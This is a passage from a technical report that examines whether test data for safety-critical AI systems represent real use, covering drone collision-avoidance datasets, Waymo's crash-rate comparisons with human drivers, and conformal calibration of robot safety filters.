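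Stefani and colleagues accept a parameter only if every bin contains data and both measures are within tolerance. Four of the eight parameters pass, and empty bins are enough to fail the other four. The reported shares of filled bins are not all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 bins, so they must come from a different grid or way of counting.

The altitude data may have been rated "Fail" because the target distribution was a poor one. Real encounters that need a collision avoidance system happen mostly at small differences in altitude, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the broad normal distribution partly caused the bad rating. They recommend replacing it with distributions from surveillance records. Until someone does, the 1.04 measures the distance between the simulations and an educated guess, and the distance from either to real traffic is unknown.

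### Measuring the mismatch

Let p be the probability that the target gives to a bin, q the share of the data in it, and n the number of rows. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences:

χ² = n × Σ (q − p)² / p

If the rows are independent draws from the target distribution, the test statistic averages one less than the number of bins. With 100 bins, it averages 99 and exceeds 123 only 5% of the time, so the usual test rejects the target distribution when the statistic exceeds 123.

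Because χ² is proportional to the number of rows, n, the test can reject a very small deviation when the dataset is large. Suppose that the intruder should be above the pilot's own aircraft in 50% of rows, and in the data it is above in 50.2%. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.016, far below the limit of 3.84 for two bins. With two million rows, the same 0.2-point difference gives 32, and the test rejects. Stefani and colleagues give this explanation for their result on time to closest approach in the vertical system, where the histogram is almost flat, like the target, but the test rejected it for every number of bins they tried.

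Stefani and colleagues took the test from ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. That report concerned a model that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment, and it compared the durations of flight phases with normal distributions in the ODD. According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA had the opposite problem of a limited data set, and small or empty bins made the test unreliable. The test also sometimes rejected data that looked right on a plot, and its result changed with the significance level.

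A small data set can also pass the test when its proportions are wrong. The usual rule of thumb requires at least five expected rows per bin, or 500 rows for 100 equally likely bins. With 500 rows, the test would pass a mismatch that Stefani and colleagues rate "Moderate" on their scale for Cramér's V more than half the time. Treating a pass as evidence of representativeness therefore rewards a team for collecting little data.

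Cramér's V removes the sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

In the example of the 0.2-point difference, V is 0.004 for both sample sizes. Stefani and colleagues follow conventions from psychology research and call values under 0.10 "Excellent" and values of 0.40 or more "Fail". With 1.97 million independent rows in 100 bins, the chi-squared test rejects more often than not once V reaches about 0.0035.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

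D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

D is zero when the data match the target, and it grows quickly when a bin holds much less than its target share. If a bin that should contain data is empty, D is infinite, so Stefani and colleagues treat an empty bin as if it held one millionth of the data. If the target is uniform over 100 bins, seven are empty, and the rest are evenly filled, D is 0.58, a "Fail" because it exceeds their limit of 0.50. With a share of one in ten thousand for empty bins, D would be 0.26, or "Moderate". They used one documented value for all parameters, which makes the results reproducible, but a rating that depends on this value should be interpreted with care.

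### Why the two measures disagree

For relative altitude, the divergence gives "Fail" and Cramér's V gives "Good". Stefani and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. Empty bins can't explain the bearing result, because more than 99% of bearing bins contain data. One empty bin out of 100 adds only about 0.09 to the divergence, and bearing scored 1.12.

A difference in the formula is the more likely cause. For time to closest approach in the vertical system, V is 0.0013. The formula above would then give a χ² under 4, far below the 99 expected by chance, and the test could not have rejected the null hypothesis. But Stefani and colleagues report a rejection by many orders of magnitude. Their discussion describes V as normalised by the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size, which for 100 bins makes it smaller by a factor of √99, or about 10. Their divergence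 figures mostly support this. For small mismatches D is roughly V²/2, so the V of 0.0060 for time to closest approach in the horizontal system implies a D of 0.00002, whereas ten times that V implies 0.0018, close to the reported 0.0019.

If that is what happened, the printed formula gives about 1.67 for relative altitude, 2.3 for vertical speed, 2.8 for bearing and 5.5 for relative heading. All four are well above 0.40, so both measures now fail the same parameters. The rating for distance to the intruder changes from "Excellent" to "Moderate". The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.40 belong to the formula without the extra division, so a team that uses them on the divided version will pass data that it should reject.

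Both measures also limit the total variation distance, which is at most half of V as printed and at most √(D/2). A divergence just under 0.05, rated "Excellent", is therefore compatible with a total variation distance of nearly 0.16. Even the divergence of 0.0002 for time to closest approach only guarantees a distance of at most 0.01, the same one-percentage-point gap that turned a supportable failure rate of 0.1% into 1.1%. These distances are for single parameters, and the distance between the joint distributions of all parameters is at least as large.

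### Rows that follow one another

EASA's wording includes "independently", and the chi-squared test assumes independence. Successive rows of a simulated encounter depend on one another, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of encounters than to 1.97 million. A single encounter with an unusual heading can put perhaps hundreds of rows in one bin, which also inflates χ².

For time to closest approach, the dependence can instead lower the divergence, because the time counts down at the same rate in every encounter. If a simulator records one encounter ten times a second for its last 40 seconds, each of the 100 bins receives exactly four rows, and the divergence is zero. Stefani and colleagues say they chose a uniform target because of this countdown. Their best-rated parameter would therefore have received the same rating from a single encounter, so the rating is no evidence that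 the encounters are varied or realistic.

Testing one state per encounter would avoid much of this. The team could take the altitude difference, headings and speeds at 30 seconds before closest approach, when the avoidance manoeuvre begins, and compare them with the target. Separate encounters in a randomised simulation are roughly independent, and the smaller sample size would make the chi-squared test usable again.

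Independence between data sets is a similar problem, because Stefani and colleagues assume it without assessing it. EASA explains that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. A random split of simulator rows satisfies this, but it can put one state in the training set and the state a tenth of a second later in the test set. A safer reading would be to put each whole encounter in a single set.

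### Counting combinations

The table treats each parameter on its own. In another paper from the same project, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, count the combinations. Their procedure for the vertical system runs as follows:

1. Merge parameters that describe much the same thing. The vertical system has only five, so they merged none.
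2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Use these dependences to remove combinations that cannot lead to a collision.
4. Cut each remaining range into bins, with finer bins where safety depends on the parameter more strongly.
5. Call a combination of bins covered if at least one row falls into it, list the combinations that are not covered, and simulate those.

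The full grid has 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advice, which makes 55,296,000 combinations. The intruder always flew level in the simulations, so its vertical speed gets only one bin. The previous advice also gets one bin, because it does not describe the geometry of an encounter. This leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations, of which the 1.97 million rows cover 6,455, or 3.36%.

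Two constraints shrink the grid further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to come within 100 feet vertically in the time left, 100 feet being the limit for a near mid-air collision. It assumes that aircraft climb or descend at no more than the permitted 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. The second removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together they leave 76,416 combinations, of which the data cover 2,001, or 2.62%. The constraints therefore removed as harmless more than two thirds of the combinations that the data had covered.

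Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but the second constraint does. Suppose the pilot's own aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 600 feet a minute, one second before closest approach. The constraint removes this case because the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, but they will pass with 60 feet between them, well inside the 100-foot limit. The constraint also assumes that the current vertical speed will not change, although the most alarming error of such a system would be to advise a pilot who is moving away from the intruder to turn back towards it.

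Covering all 192,000 combinations is also more than LM-16 requires. Pairwise coverage requires only that each bin of one parameter occurs together with each bin of every other. Three parameters give 100 × 32 + 100 × 60 + 32 × 60 = 11,120 pairs, and every row covers three of them, so 6,000 well-chosen rows might be enough. Software testers like pairwise coverage because it needs so few rows and because many faults depend on only one or two settings.

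A collision requires a small altitude difference, a vertical speed that closes it, and little time left, all at once. A data set can contain every pair of these conditions without containing an imminent collision. For example, it might include only encounters where the aircraft are at similar altitudes with little time left but moving apart vertically, encounters where they converge with little time left but from a harmless altitude difference, and encounters where they converge at similar altitudes with a minute left.

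A covered combination may also contain only one row. That row shows that the simulation reached the region, but, as Stefani and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the model behaves correctly there.

ForMuLA used a simpler version of the same idea. It divided the domain into combinations of mission pattern and operating environment and relied on visual inspection of a plot to decide whether each had enough examples. The newer method has an advantage here, because any threshold is easier to dispute than a visual judgement.

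### Full coverage with the wrong failure rate

Neither paper reports how often the collision avoidance systems failed, so the data don't directly show how a wrong mix of encounters changes the failure rate, but an invented example can. Suppose a system fails in 2% of one kind of encounter, perhaps those with a fast-turning intruder, and in 0.01% of all others. Suppose also that the difficult kind makes up 1% of the test data and 10% of encounters in use.

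In the test, the failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.0003. In use, it is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.0001, or 0.0021, which is seven times higher. Both data sets cover the whole domain, since each contains both kinds of encounter. A team that saw 30 failures in 100,000 independent test encounters would state an upper limit of 0.0004 at 95% confidence, and the real rate would be about five times that limit.

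The next table adds the reverse case, in which the difficult encounters are too common in the test.

| Share of difficult encounters in the test | Share in use | Tested failure rate | Failure rate in use | Divergence D | V as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.0021 | 0.14, Good | 0.30, Poor |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0021 | 0.0003 | 0.07, Good | 0.90, Fail |

The divergence for the dangerous mismatch falls in the "Good" band on the scale of Stefani and colleagues, which is generally acceptable if the team gives a rationale. Cramér's V does better on that row but is three times larger for the harmless mismatch, where the test overstates the risk. V divides by the target share, so it is most sensitive to conditions that are over-represented in the data. Neither measure uses the failure rates, which are needed to tell which mismatches are dangerous.

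Finer bins make the problem worse if V includes the extra division. Suppose a parameter has 100 bins, one of which holds the difficult encounters, and the data match the target in relative terms across the other 99. The printed formula still gives 0.30, but the version with the extra division gives 0.03, which is rated "Excellent". If the team knows the real frequencies, it can correct the estimate by reweighting the test results, without using these ratings.

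Matching each parameter separately would not be enough either. For example, a small altitude difference and a fast closing speed might each occur in 10% of encounters, in the test and in use. The system might fail 2% of the time when both occur together and 0.01% of the time otherwise.

| Encounter | Share in the test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Small altitude difference and fast closing | 1% | 8% |
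| Small altitude difference only | 9% | 2% |
| Fast closing only | 9% | 2% |
| Neither | 81% | 88% |

The simulator drew the two conditions independently, but in real traffic they tend to occur together, perhaps because both are typical of the airspace around airports. The tested failure rate is again 0.0003, and the rate in use is 0.0017. All four combinations occur in the test data, so pairwise and full coverage are both 100%. The divergence and V are zero for each parameter. This data set would pass the checks for representativeness and completeness that Stefani and colleagues propose, but it would understate the failure rate almost sixfold.

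Stefani and colleagues state that they leave the joint density of the parameters out of scope. With three or four parameters, a team could compare joint histograms if it had enough independent encounters and, above all, a target joint distribution. An expert may be able to sketch the typical spread of altitude differences, but few would claim to know how that spread varies with closing speed, heading and time left.

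### Completeness against representativeness

The two properties that EASA requires also conflict. If a combination occurs once in ten million encounters, a data set with the right proportions needs about ten million encounters to contain it once. Simulating the missing combinations on purpose is much faster but distorts the proportions. Stefani and colleagues check the proportions first, because adding data afterwards would invalidate the check of combinations. But filling in the missing combinations then changes the proportions, so both checks may have to be repeated. Keeping two data sets avoids this, one built for coverage to find failures and one sampled like real traffic to estimate how often they happen.

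Some of the methods in EASA's concept paper have the same tension. They come from MLEAP, an EU-funded research project that EASA initiated and the engineering firm Airbus Protect led, with drone collision avoidance as one of three test cases. One method plots the data in two or three dimensions using principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation, and treats clusters and empty areas as possible signs of incompleteness. The suggested remedy is to thin the clusters or fill the gaps. Real encounters cluster, so a data set that passes this check is likely to have the wrong frequencies. Another method compares the training set with the test set. It would detect a poor split of the data but would miss a simulator that misrepresents traffic, because both sets come from that simulator.

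In its concept paper, EASA concludes from MLEAP that completeness has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and mostly with a good deal of expert judgement. EASA names getting reliable information about the distributions in the ODD as one of the main difficulties.

### Deriving the domain from the data

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also at the German Aerospace Center, compute the domain from recorded states instead of checking data against a domain that experts wrote down. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded state and combine these functions into a score between 0 and 1, which is high near recorded states and falls with distance from them. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

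The result follows the data more closely than the simplest alternative, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. In one test, they cut a region out of the vertical system's domain. The convex shape wrongly included 54.7% of the points in that region, while their method included 4.2%, or 0.55% after they supplied points from the region as counterexamples.

They set the threshold by split conformal prediction, using recorded states that they had not used to construct the domain. With a tolerated error of 10%, a new state from the same source falls outside the domain at most 10% of the time. This holds if the new state is exchangeable with the held-out ones. The boundary of the domain therefore depends on assuming exchangeability, which a safety case would use the domain to argue for.

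The unit of exchangeability is also a problem here. If the held-out rows come from the same encounters as the others, each has close neighbours among the recorded states and scores high. States from new encounters have no such neighbours, so more than 10% of them may fall outside.

Christensen and colleagues compared the domain their method derived from data with the expert-defined domain, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the expert's domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside that domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the simulations had never visited large parts of it. The low acceptance rate is a useful warning if the simulations covered too little, but it may be a correction to the expert's domain if that was drawn too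 widely. The data alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

The method uses the support of the data, meaning which states occur, and deliberately ignores how often they occur. Before constructing the domain, Christensen and colleagues merge rows that the recording equipment cannot distinguish, and keep the visit counts only as a record. A state that the simulator visited 100,000 times therefore affects the domain no more than one it visited once. In the first invented example, fast-turning intruders would be inside the derived domain whether they made up 1% or 10% of the data.

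During operation, the team can count how many states fall outside the derived domain without needing labels. If the share is clearly above the tolerated 10%, the new states do not resemble the recorded ones. A share near 10% is weaker evidence of a match, because the mix of states inside the boundary may have changed completely. Christensen and colleagues drew all their test data from the same processes as the recorded states, and have not evaluated how the method performs when operation differs from development.

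## Driverless taxis and whether past miles represent the next city

The German Aerospace Center could choose which encounters to simulate, but a driverless taxi company has much less choice because its riders decide where and when the cars drive. Its miles come from real traffic, so simulator accuracy is not a concern, but they reflect the travel habits of past customers in the cities where it has operated. Before the company opens in a new city, its safety case needs an argument that those miles are evidence about that city.

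### Operational profiles and failure-free miles

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularised the operational profile in 1993. He recommended listing what users do with a program and how often, then testing in the same proportions, so that the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use. In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, showed that such testing can prove little even when the proportions match perfectly. If nothing else is known about a program, t hours without a failure give about an even chance of another t hours without one. A claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore needs about a billion hours of testing.

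Nuclear engineers could accept this limit because their reliability targets were lower. The shutdown system of the Sizewell B reactor in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) describe in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. The first assumption that the engineering standard IEC 61508 attaches to such claims is that test demands follow the same distribution as demands in operation.

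Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. They model each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability of a fatality. They acknowledge that this may not hold, but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical scenarios. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a company needs 275 million fatality-free miles to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no worse. The RAND Corporation had already published the 275 million figure.

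Zhao and colleagues then let the company use what it knew before road testing. Suppose it has confidence θ that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Write p for the human rate and ε for the rate 100 times lower. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, could sit anywhere above ε, and the worst place is just above p, where a fatality-free record takes longest to refute it. With that worst case, the number of fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence is very nearly

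n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds of 95 to 5. For θ = 0.9 this gives 69 million miles, and for θ = 0.1 it gives 476 million. The prior judgement about the design moves the answer by a factor of seven, which is a lot of weight for a number that no road test produced.

Moving to another city adds a second judgement, the confidence φ that the fatality rate in City B is no higher than in City A, where the cars have driven 69 million fatality-free miles. If φ is 1, City B needs no miles of its own. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what City A needed.

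The formula also limits what miles in City A can show. With φ at 0.99, about 93 million miles in A would have made testing in B unnecessary. But if φ is below 0.955, no number of miles in A is enough, because a clean record there cannot rule out that A is safe and B is not. To claim 95% confidence in B from miles in A alone, a company must already be slightly more than 95% sure that the two cities are alike in the way that matters. Zhao and colleagues take φ as given. In this report's terms, φ is the company's confidence in its representativeness claim, and that confidence has to come from knowledge of the two cities.

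Whether the miles are statistically independent of each other is a separate concern. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include doubt about independence in the same kind of worst-case calculation.

### A bound for a changed mix

A company can often say more than "the cities are alike". It may know that the new city has more night trips or more rain. Bishop and Povyakalo turn such knowledge into a bound. Divide the domain into classes of demand, and suppose the system passed all n_i tests in class i. If its true failure rate in that class is q_i, the chance of a clean record across all classes is at most exp(−Σ q_i n_i). Rates that would make a clean record less likely than α are ruled out at confidence 1 − α, which leaves those with

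Σ q_i n_i ≤ ln(1/α)

For 95% confidence the right-hand side is 3.0. If class i makes up a share p_i of real use, the failure rate in use is Σ p_i q_i. The worst case spends the whole allowance of 3.0 on the class where it does most damage, the one with the largest p_i/n_i. So

failure rate in use ≤ max(p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

Suppose a taxi company has 3,000 trips without a failure, 2,700 by day and 300 at night. In a city with the same mix, p_i/n_i is 1/3,000 for both classes and the bound is 0.1%. In a new city where 40% of trips are at night, p_i/n_i for the night class is 0.4/300, and the bound rises to 0.4%. It rises fourfold because the night share does. In Bishop and Povyakalo's interpretation, only 750 of the trips still count as relevant tests. These are all 300 night trips and 450 of the day trips, the largest subset with the new city's proportions.

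This bound is far tighter than the inequality with total variation distance, which would allow a failure rate of 30.1% because the two mixes are 0.3 apart. Under this bound, the company can also bring the limit back to 0.1% for the new city, and keep it there for the old one, by adding 900 night trips without a failure.

A change in the mix of demands matters most when a rare class becomes more common. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. If that class grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1% (an exact calculation gives 4.0%). Adding 300 tests in that class lowers the bound to 0.22%.

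An estimate for the new city still requires knowing, at least roughly, what share of trips there falls in each class. It also requires trips in each class, such as night trips, to fail as often there as in the old city, which is harder to check. If a class has no tests, its entire share counts as failures, as with use outside the scope in the stop-sign case.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

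The bound applies only to a record without failures. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had crashes, so it estimates crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Counting crashes regardless of fault, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse.

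| Area | Miles to June 2026 (millions) | Share of miles to March 2026 | Share of miles April to June | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 36.5% | 22.8% | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 30.4% | 30.3% | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 23.5% | 30.1% | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 7.2% | 10.4% | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2.4% | 6.4% | 0.81 | 6.44 |

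Based on the mileage that Waymo published for March and June, Phoenix supplied more than a third of the miles up to March but less than a quarter of those in the next three months, so the operational profile is changing while Waymo measures it. Within these five cities, the change has little effect on the overall crash rate. Weighting each city's rate by the mix of miles from the latest three months gives 0.70 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67.

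A fair comparison also has to allow for where the taxis drive inside each city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. They work out the human crash rate in each cell from police reports and traffic counts, then average the cells according to the taxis' mileage:

benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Σ Waymo miles

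The reweighting described in the first section, applied to the human record, estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove where the taxis drive. In San Francisco, it raised the rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in Phoenix and 1.21 in Los Angeles. Taxis spend more of their time in busy commercial districts, where people crash more. For serious injuries in Los Angeles, the factor was 0.99, and there were too few fatal crashes to show a clear effect in any city.

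Time of day was harder to correct for, because the traffic counts are annual averages. Chen and colleagues could do it only in San Francisco, using estimates from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles there between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. The correction raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. The researchers had no data to correct for place and time together.

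In 2026 Waymo's researchers found a new source of hourly traffic data, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use in *Do time of day and day of week matter* to build benchmarks by hour and weekday. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) summarises the results. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times the average at weekends. Only 1.5% of human mileage falls in these hours, so an overall average hides the higher rates. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. More than half of that difference (189 crashes) came between 8 pm and 4 am.

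Mismatches of this size are unlikely to overturn the main result. If the factor of 1.38 still holds in San Francisco, dropping the correction would change the reduction in injury crashes there from 90% to about 86%. Across the five cities, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for the taxis to be no better than human drivers. The claim is well supported for past driving in these cities, although Waymo did nearly all of the analysis itself.

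The Safety Impact page's correction adjusts for place but not for time of day or weather. Nobody records how many miles people drive in the rain, and Waymo suspends service in the heaviest rain and fog while human drivers carry on. The comparison also excludes freeways, for which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues compiled separate benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. Chen and colleagues point out that the correction also misses season and anything that varies within a cell, such as whether a car takes a main road or a side street. The human data omit many minor crashes as well. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, a national estimate that may be wrong for a given city.

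The benchmark matches human drivers to the taxis by square kilometre and yearly average, which is coarser than Quartz (2026) suggested when it described them as "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe". The human drivers include drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars.

When mileage data are missing, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types among crashes that happened. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars and human drivers. The method doesn't need traffic counts, but without them it can't show whether either group crashes more often.

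### School buses in Austin

Waymo's service in Austin tested whether past miles represent the next city, and it revealed a problem that crash statistics do not record. In the school year that began in August 2025, the city's school district counted about twenty times that Waymo cars drove past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. American traffic law requires drivers to wait because children may be crossing. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that October after a similar case in Atlanta. In December, Waymo issued a recall covering about 3,000 cars, which it carried out as a software update. The district reported further cases after the update.

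Chen and colleagues describe the domain as of mid-2024 as nearly all surface streets with speed limits up to 50 mph, with few restrictions. A stopped school bus on a residential street was inside that domain, so the allowance for use outside the scope would not have covered these cases.

The better explanation is that the condition was inside the domain but underrepresented in the taxis' miles. School buses load and unload children in two short windows on school days. In San Francisco, the one city for which Chen and colleagues had hourly figures, only 9.0% of the taxis' miles fell between 6 and 9 am, against 14.9% for human drivers. A fleet that mostly carries people going out in the evening encounters less of the morning school run than ordinary traffic does.

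Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Twenty cases in one city within months means the fleet was meeting stopped buses fairly often. The cases that followed the update suggest the problem was hard to fix even after Waymo knew about it. The failure rate is unclear because the count of violations comes without a count of the buses the cars stopped for correctly.

The published comparison shows none of this. Austin has the lowest rate of injury crashes of the five cities and no serious injuries. Driving past a stopped bus usually hurts nobody, so an analysis of crashes misses it until a car hits a child. Reweighting would not have helped either, because it only changes how much each recorded crash counts, and no crashes of this kind had been recorded.

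Bishop and Povyakalo's approach fits the problem better because it treats stopped school buses as a separate class with its own number of tests. Three hundred staged encounters without a failure, spread over different streets, lighting and traffic, would support a claim that the failure rate is under 1% per encounter. A company can run these tests on a closed course in a few weeks, but it first has to identify school buses as a class.

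### Frequencies before and after a launch

Waymo has a safety case for each release of its system and doesn't base its decision to launch on crash comparisons, which it describes as a check afterwards. But it also expects good results from that check to make it more credible that the same process will reduce crashes by a comparable amount in the places it opens next. That is a claim that past cities represent future ones, with the city as the unit of exchangeability.

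If the five cities and the next one were exchangeable, the next would have a one in six chance of having the highest crash rate. The claim that it is "no worse than Los Angeles", the highest of the five, would then hold with 83% probability, and reaching 95% would take 19 cities. This calculation ignores the noise in each city's estimate. Waymo also does not choose cities, or districts within them, at random. Its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a quiet district where people crash less than elsewhere in the city. Its early fleet in Arizona served only Chandler, where the correction factor was 1.01. Starting on easier streets is sensible, but the resulting record will underestimate the crash rate on harder ones.

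A company can measure much of the new city's profile before the first ride. Public data give traffic volumes by road, and police reports show where human drivers have crashed. Waymo's second study of 2026 compiled fatal-crash rates for the 50 largest urban areas in the United States, and the surface-street rate in Memphis was 8.4 times Boston's. The company can use these data, along with weather records, school calendars and bus routes, to estimate most of the p_i in the bound and see which classes need extra tests.

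But human risk is a poor guide to the taxis' own risk. Los Angeles has the second-lowest human benchmark in the table and the highest crash rate for Waymo. Human rates vary by a factor of 3.4 across cities, while Waymo's vary by a factor of 1.7, and the cities rank in a different order. A city's human crash rate helps set the standard for the taxis but doesn't predict how well they will do.

A company can observe rider demand only after service starts. In San Francisco, the correction factor began below 1 and rose as Waymo extended its service to the northeast of the city, and the pattern of trips settled only in the second half of the first 5.9 million miles. Waymo now opens service in stages. In Dallas and Houston, it took its first riders from a list of interested people in February 2026 and admitted everyone in August. Opening in stages limits the damage from a wrong forecast, but people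 who sign up early may travel differently from those who come later. The World Cup also brought over a million visitors to Houston during its first months of service, so demand then was hardly typical.

Crash rates take even longer to estimate. Atlanta's rate of 0.81 injury crashes per million miles is based on about seven crashes, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 1.67. The whole interval is well below the human benchmark of 6.44, but it is too wide to show whether the taxis have a higher rate in Atlanta than in Phoenix.

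In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271 million miles driven there contain almost no evidence about driving in snow. Weather records show how often it snows in Denver, but Waymo has to drive there in winter to learn how its cars handle snow and whether people hail more or fewer taxis when it snows.

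## Robot safety filters calibrated on whole runs

Waymo's 271 million miles came from five cities, so they counted as five observations for a claim about a sixth city. Robot data has the same problem. A camera that takes 15 images a second collects 10,000 in about eleven minutes, but if the robot made 20 short runs in that time, the images cover only 20 combinations of starting position, obstacles and lighting.

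Safety filters are programs that check each command from a robot's ordinary controller and replace it if it would lead to danger. A filter needs a threshold, such as the largest error to expect in the robot's estimate of its own position. Several research groups now set that threshold with conformal prediction, using one score per run.

### What 10,000 frames are worth

If the calibration data consists of 20 runs of 500 frames each, its frames are not exchangeable with a frame from a new run, as with the delivery robot's trips. Swapping the new frame with one from a calibration run would make that run jump to another place and back within a fraction of a second, which no real run does.

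The effective sample size for the delivery robot is the number of frames divided by the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. With m frames per run and a correlation ρ between any two frames in the same run, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 500 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 100.8, and the effective sample size is 10,000/100.8, or about 99.2. Doubling the frame rate at the same correlation would raise the effective sample size only to about 99.6.

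That figure is still too high for a conformal threshold, which depends on ranks. Ninety-nine independent scores would be just enough for a 99% threshold, but 20 runs are not. In the extreme case, all frames of a run have the same score. A team that counts frames takes the 9,901st smallest of the 10,000 scores, which is the score of the worst run. A new run is worse than all 20 with probability 1/21, so the true error rate is 4.8%, nearly five times the claimed 1%. If the team counts runs instead, a new run has only 21 possible ranks, so the team cannot certify an error rate below 1/21. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 runs, however many frames each contains.

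### One score per run

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, explicitly assume in their theorem that the calibration runs and a future run, "generated under the same closed-loop data-generating process", are exchangeable. The unit is the whole run, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. In a closed loop, the robot's measurements affect its commands, and the commands affect what it measures next. Their robot is a simulated point that moves between circular obstacles and measures only its position, with some noise. Software estimates its position and velocity, and a filter keeps the estimate far enough from the obstacles for the true position to be safe too.

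The score of a run is its largest estimation error:

S = max over k of ‖true state − estimated state‖ at time k

If a run's largest sampled error is within a given radius, so is its error at every other sampled moment. Jahanshahi and Chen simulated 500 runs and tolerated a 5% chance of exceeding the radius, which makes the radius the 476th smallest of the 500 largest errors, 0.0742. A new five-second run stays within it at all of its roughly 250 sampled moments with probability at least 95%. A separate bound covers the 0.02 seconds between samples. Calibrating each moment separately and splitting the 5% evenly among them would allow an error rate of only 0.02% per moment, which would take about 5,000 runs.

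The simulation satisfies the assumption by construction, but a real robot could easily violate it. No measurement corrects the velocity estimate in this example, so any push missing from the estimator's model adds to the error. The calibration runs drew disturbances at random between −0.1 and 0.1, and these largely cancel if they are drawn afresh at every step. A steady push of 0.1, perhaps from wind or a sloping floor, stays within that range but produces a velocity error of 0.5 after five seconds, almost seven times the radius. Checking the disturbance values individually would reveal nothing unusual, because the difference is in how successive values are related.

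The exchangeable unit also includes the length of the run. Random pushes add up slowly, so the velocity error after 20 seconds is typically twice the error after five. An hour of continuous work is not 720 exchangeable five-second runs unless the robot stops and resets its estimate after each one. Even then, the guarantee would allow an average of 36 of the 720 runs to leave the radius.

Jahanshahi and Chen acknowledge that their method only suits settings where the true state can be known during calibration. On real hardware, that often means a laboratory with motion-tracking cameras, and the calibration runs then represent laboratory conditions.

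### Missed dangers and a sample of thirty

Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a paper from a 2022 robotics workshop, set out to build a warning system for drivers that misses at most 5% of dangerous situations. A prediction model forecasts where nearby road users will go, and a safety score says how close they will come. The method then needs only recorded situations that really became dangerous:

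1. Compute the predicted safety score for each of the n dangerous situations.
2. For a new situation, count how many of those scores are lower than its own.
3. Add one, divide by n + 1, and warn the driver if the result is at most 1 − ε.

The system then misses at most a share ε + 1/(n + 1) of dangers. A 5% target needs more than 19 dangerous examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough to avoid too many false alarms. With 30 examples, ε is 0.05 − 1/31, or 0.018, and the system gives no warning only when a situation looks safer than all 30 recorded dangers, which happens with probability 1/31 for a new danger.

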